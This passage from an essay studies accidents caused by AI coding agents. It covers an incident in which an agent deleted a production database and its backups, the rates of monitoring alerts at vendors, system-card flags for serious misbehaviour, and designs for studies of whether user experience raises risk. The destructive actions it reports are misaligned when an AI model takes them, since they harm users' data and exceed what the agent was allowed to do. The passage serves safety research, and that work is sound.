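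Press reports may also make experts look unusually accident-prone, because fame affects which accidents people hear about. Yue's story spread because she was a safety expert who had made what she called a "rookie mistake". The same loss would probably not have reached *Fortune* if it had happened to a student in their first week with an agent.

Early accounts can also get the damage wrong. The OECD, an association of mostly rich countries, keeps a database of AI incidents. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes "significant data loss", and Crane's account also predates Railway's recovery of the data. A researcher who relied on either account would record a temporary loss as permanent.

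*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should contain and which records companies should keep for investigators. It identifies agents' tool use and written reasoning as evidence of what caused an accident. Records of these are better evidence than an explanation the agent gives afterwards.

### Accidents per session

No company appears to publish the number of accidents per session or per action. Anthropic reports serious harm in Claude Code as a share of the sessions its safety systems had already flagged. OpenAI has released figures that are closer to an accident rate. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over five months and tens of millions of internal coding sessions. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 sessions, but an alert isn't necessarily an accident, and many of these came from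 staff deliberately testing the system.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares two models on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks drawn from the company's internal use. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is evidence that dangerous actions are becoming rarer, at least in simulation. The comparison doesn't measure how many of these actions users would have caught.

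To test whether familiarity makes agents more dangerous, a company would need to record every session, including the uneventful ones, with the model version, number of actions and approval settings. For each accident, it would also need to record what the prompt showed, how the user responded, who was harmed and whether the damage was permanent. It would need to record near misses too, because a refused command shows that the user was paying attention.

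Accident records should separate experience with agents from skill at programming, because someone could have run 750 sessions with an agent and still not know that a bare tilde in a shell command means the user's home directory. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) points out that experienced developers may be able to check generated code that people with little programming knowledge can't.

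Such a study would need to be very large. Suppose new users have a serious accident in one session in 100,000, and experienced users have a rate 30% higher. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need roughly 20 million sessions from each group, or about 200 accidents among new users and 260 among experienced ones. If experience doubled the rate, 2.5 million sessions from each group would be enough. Outside researchers can't collect that much data, but the largest vendors probably could within weeks or months.

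A case-crossover study would need far fewer sessions. A vendor could take a few hundred sessions that ended in accidents and compare each with the same user's session on the previous working day. It could check whether the task was unusual, whether the user had already answered 50 prompts, and whether they had just switched to a new model. The injured machine operators had to recall such details from memory, but a vendor could look them up in its logs. The comparison couldn't measure the effect of years of experience, but it could show whether accidents cluster late in long sessions, when Anthropic's testers caught the fewest dangerous commands.
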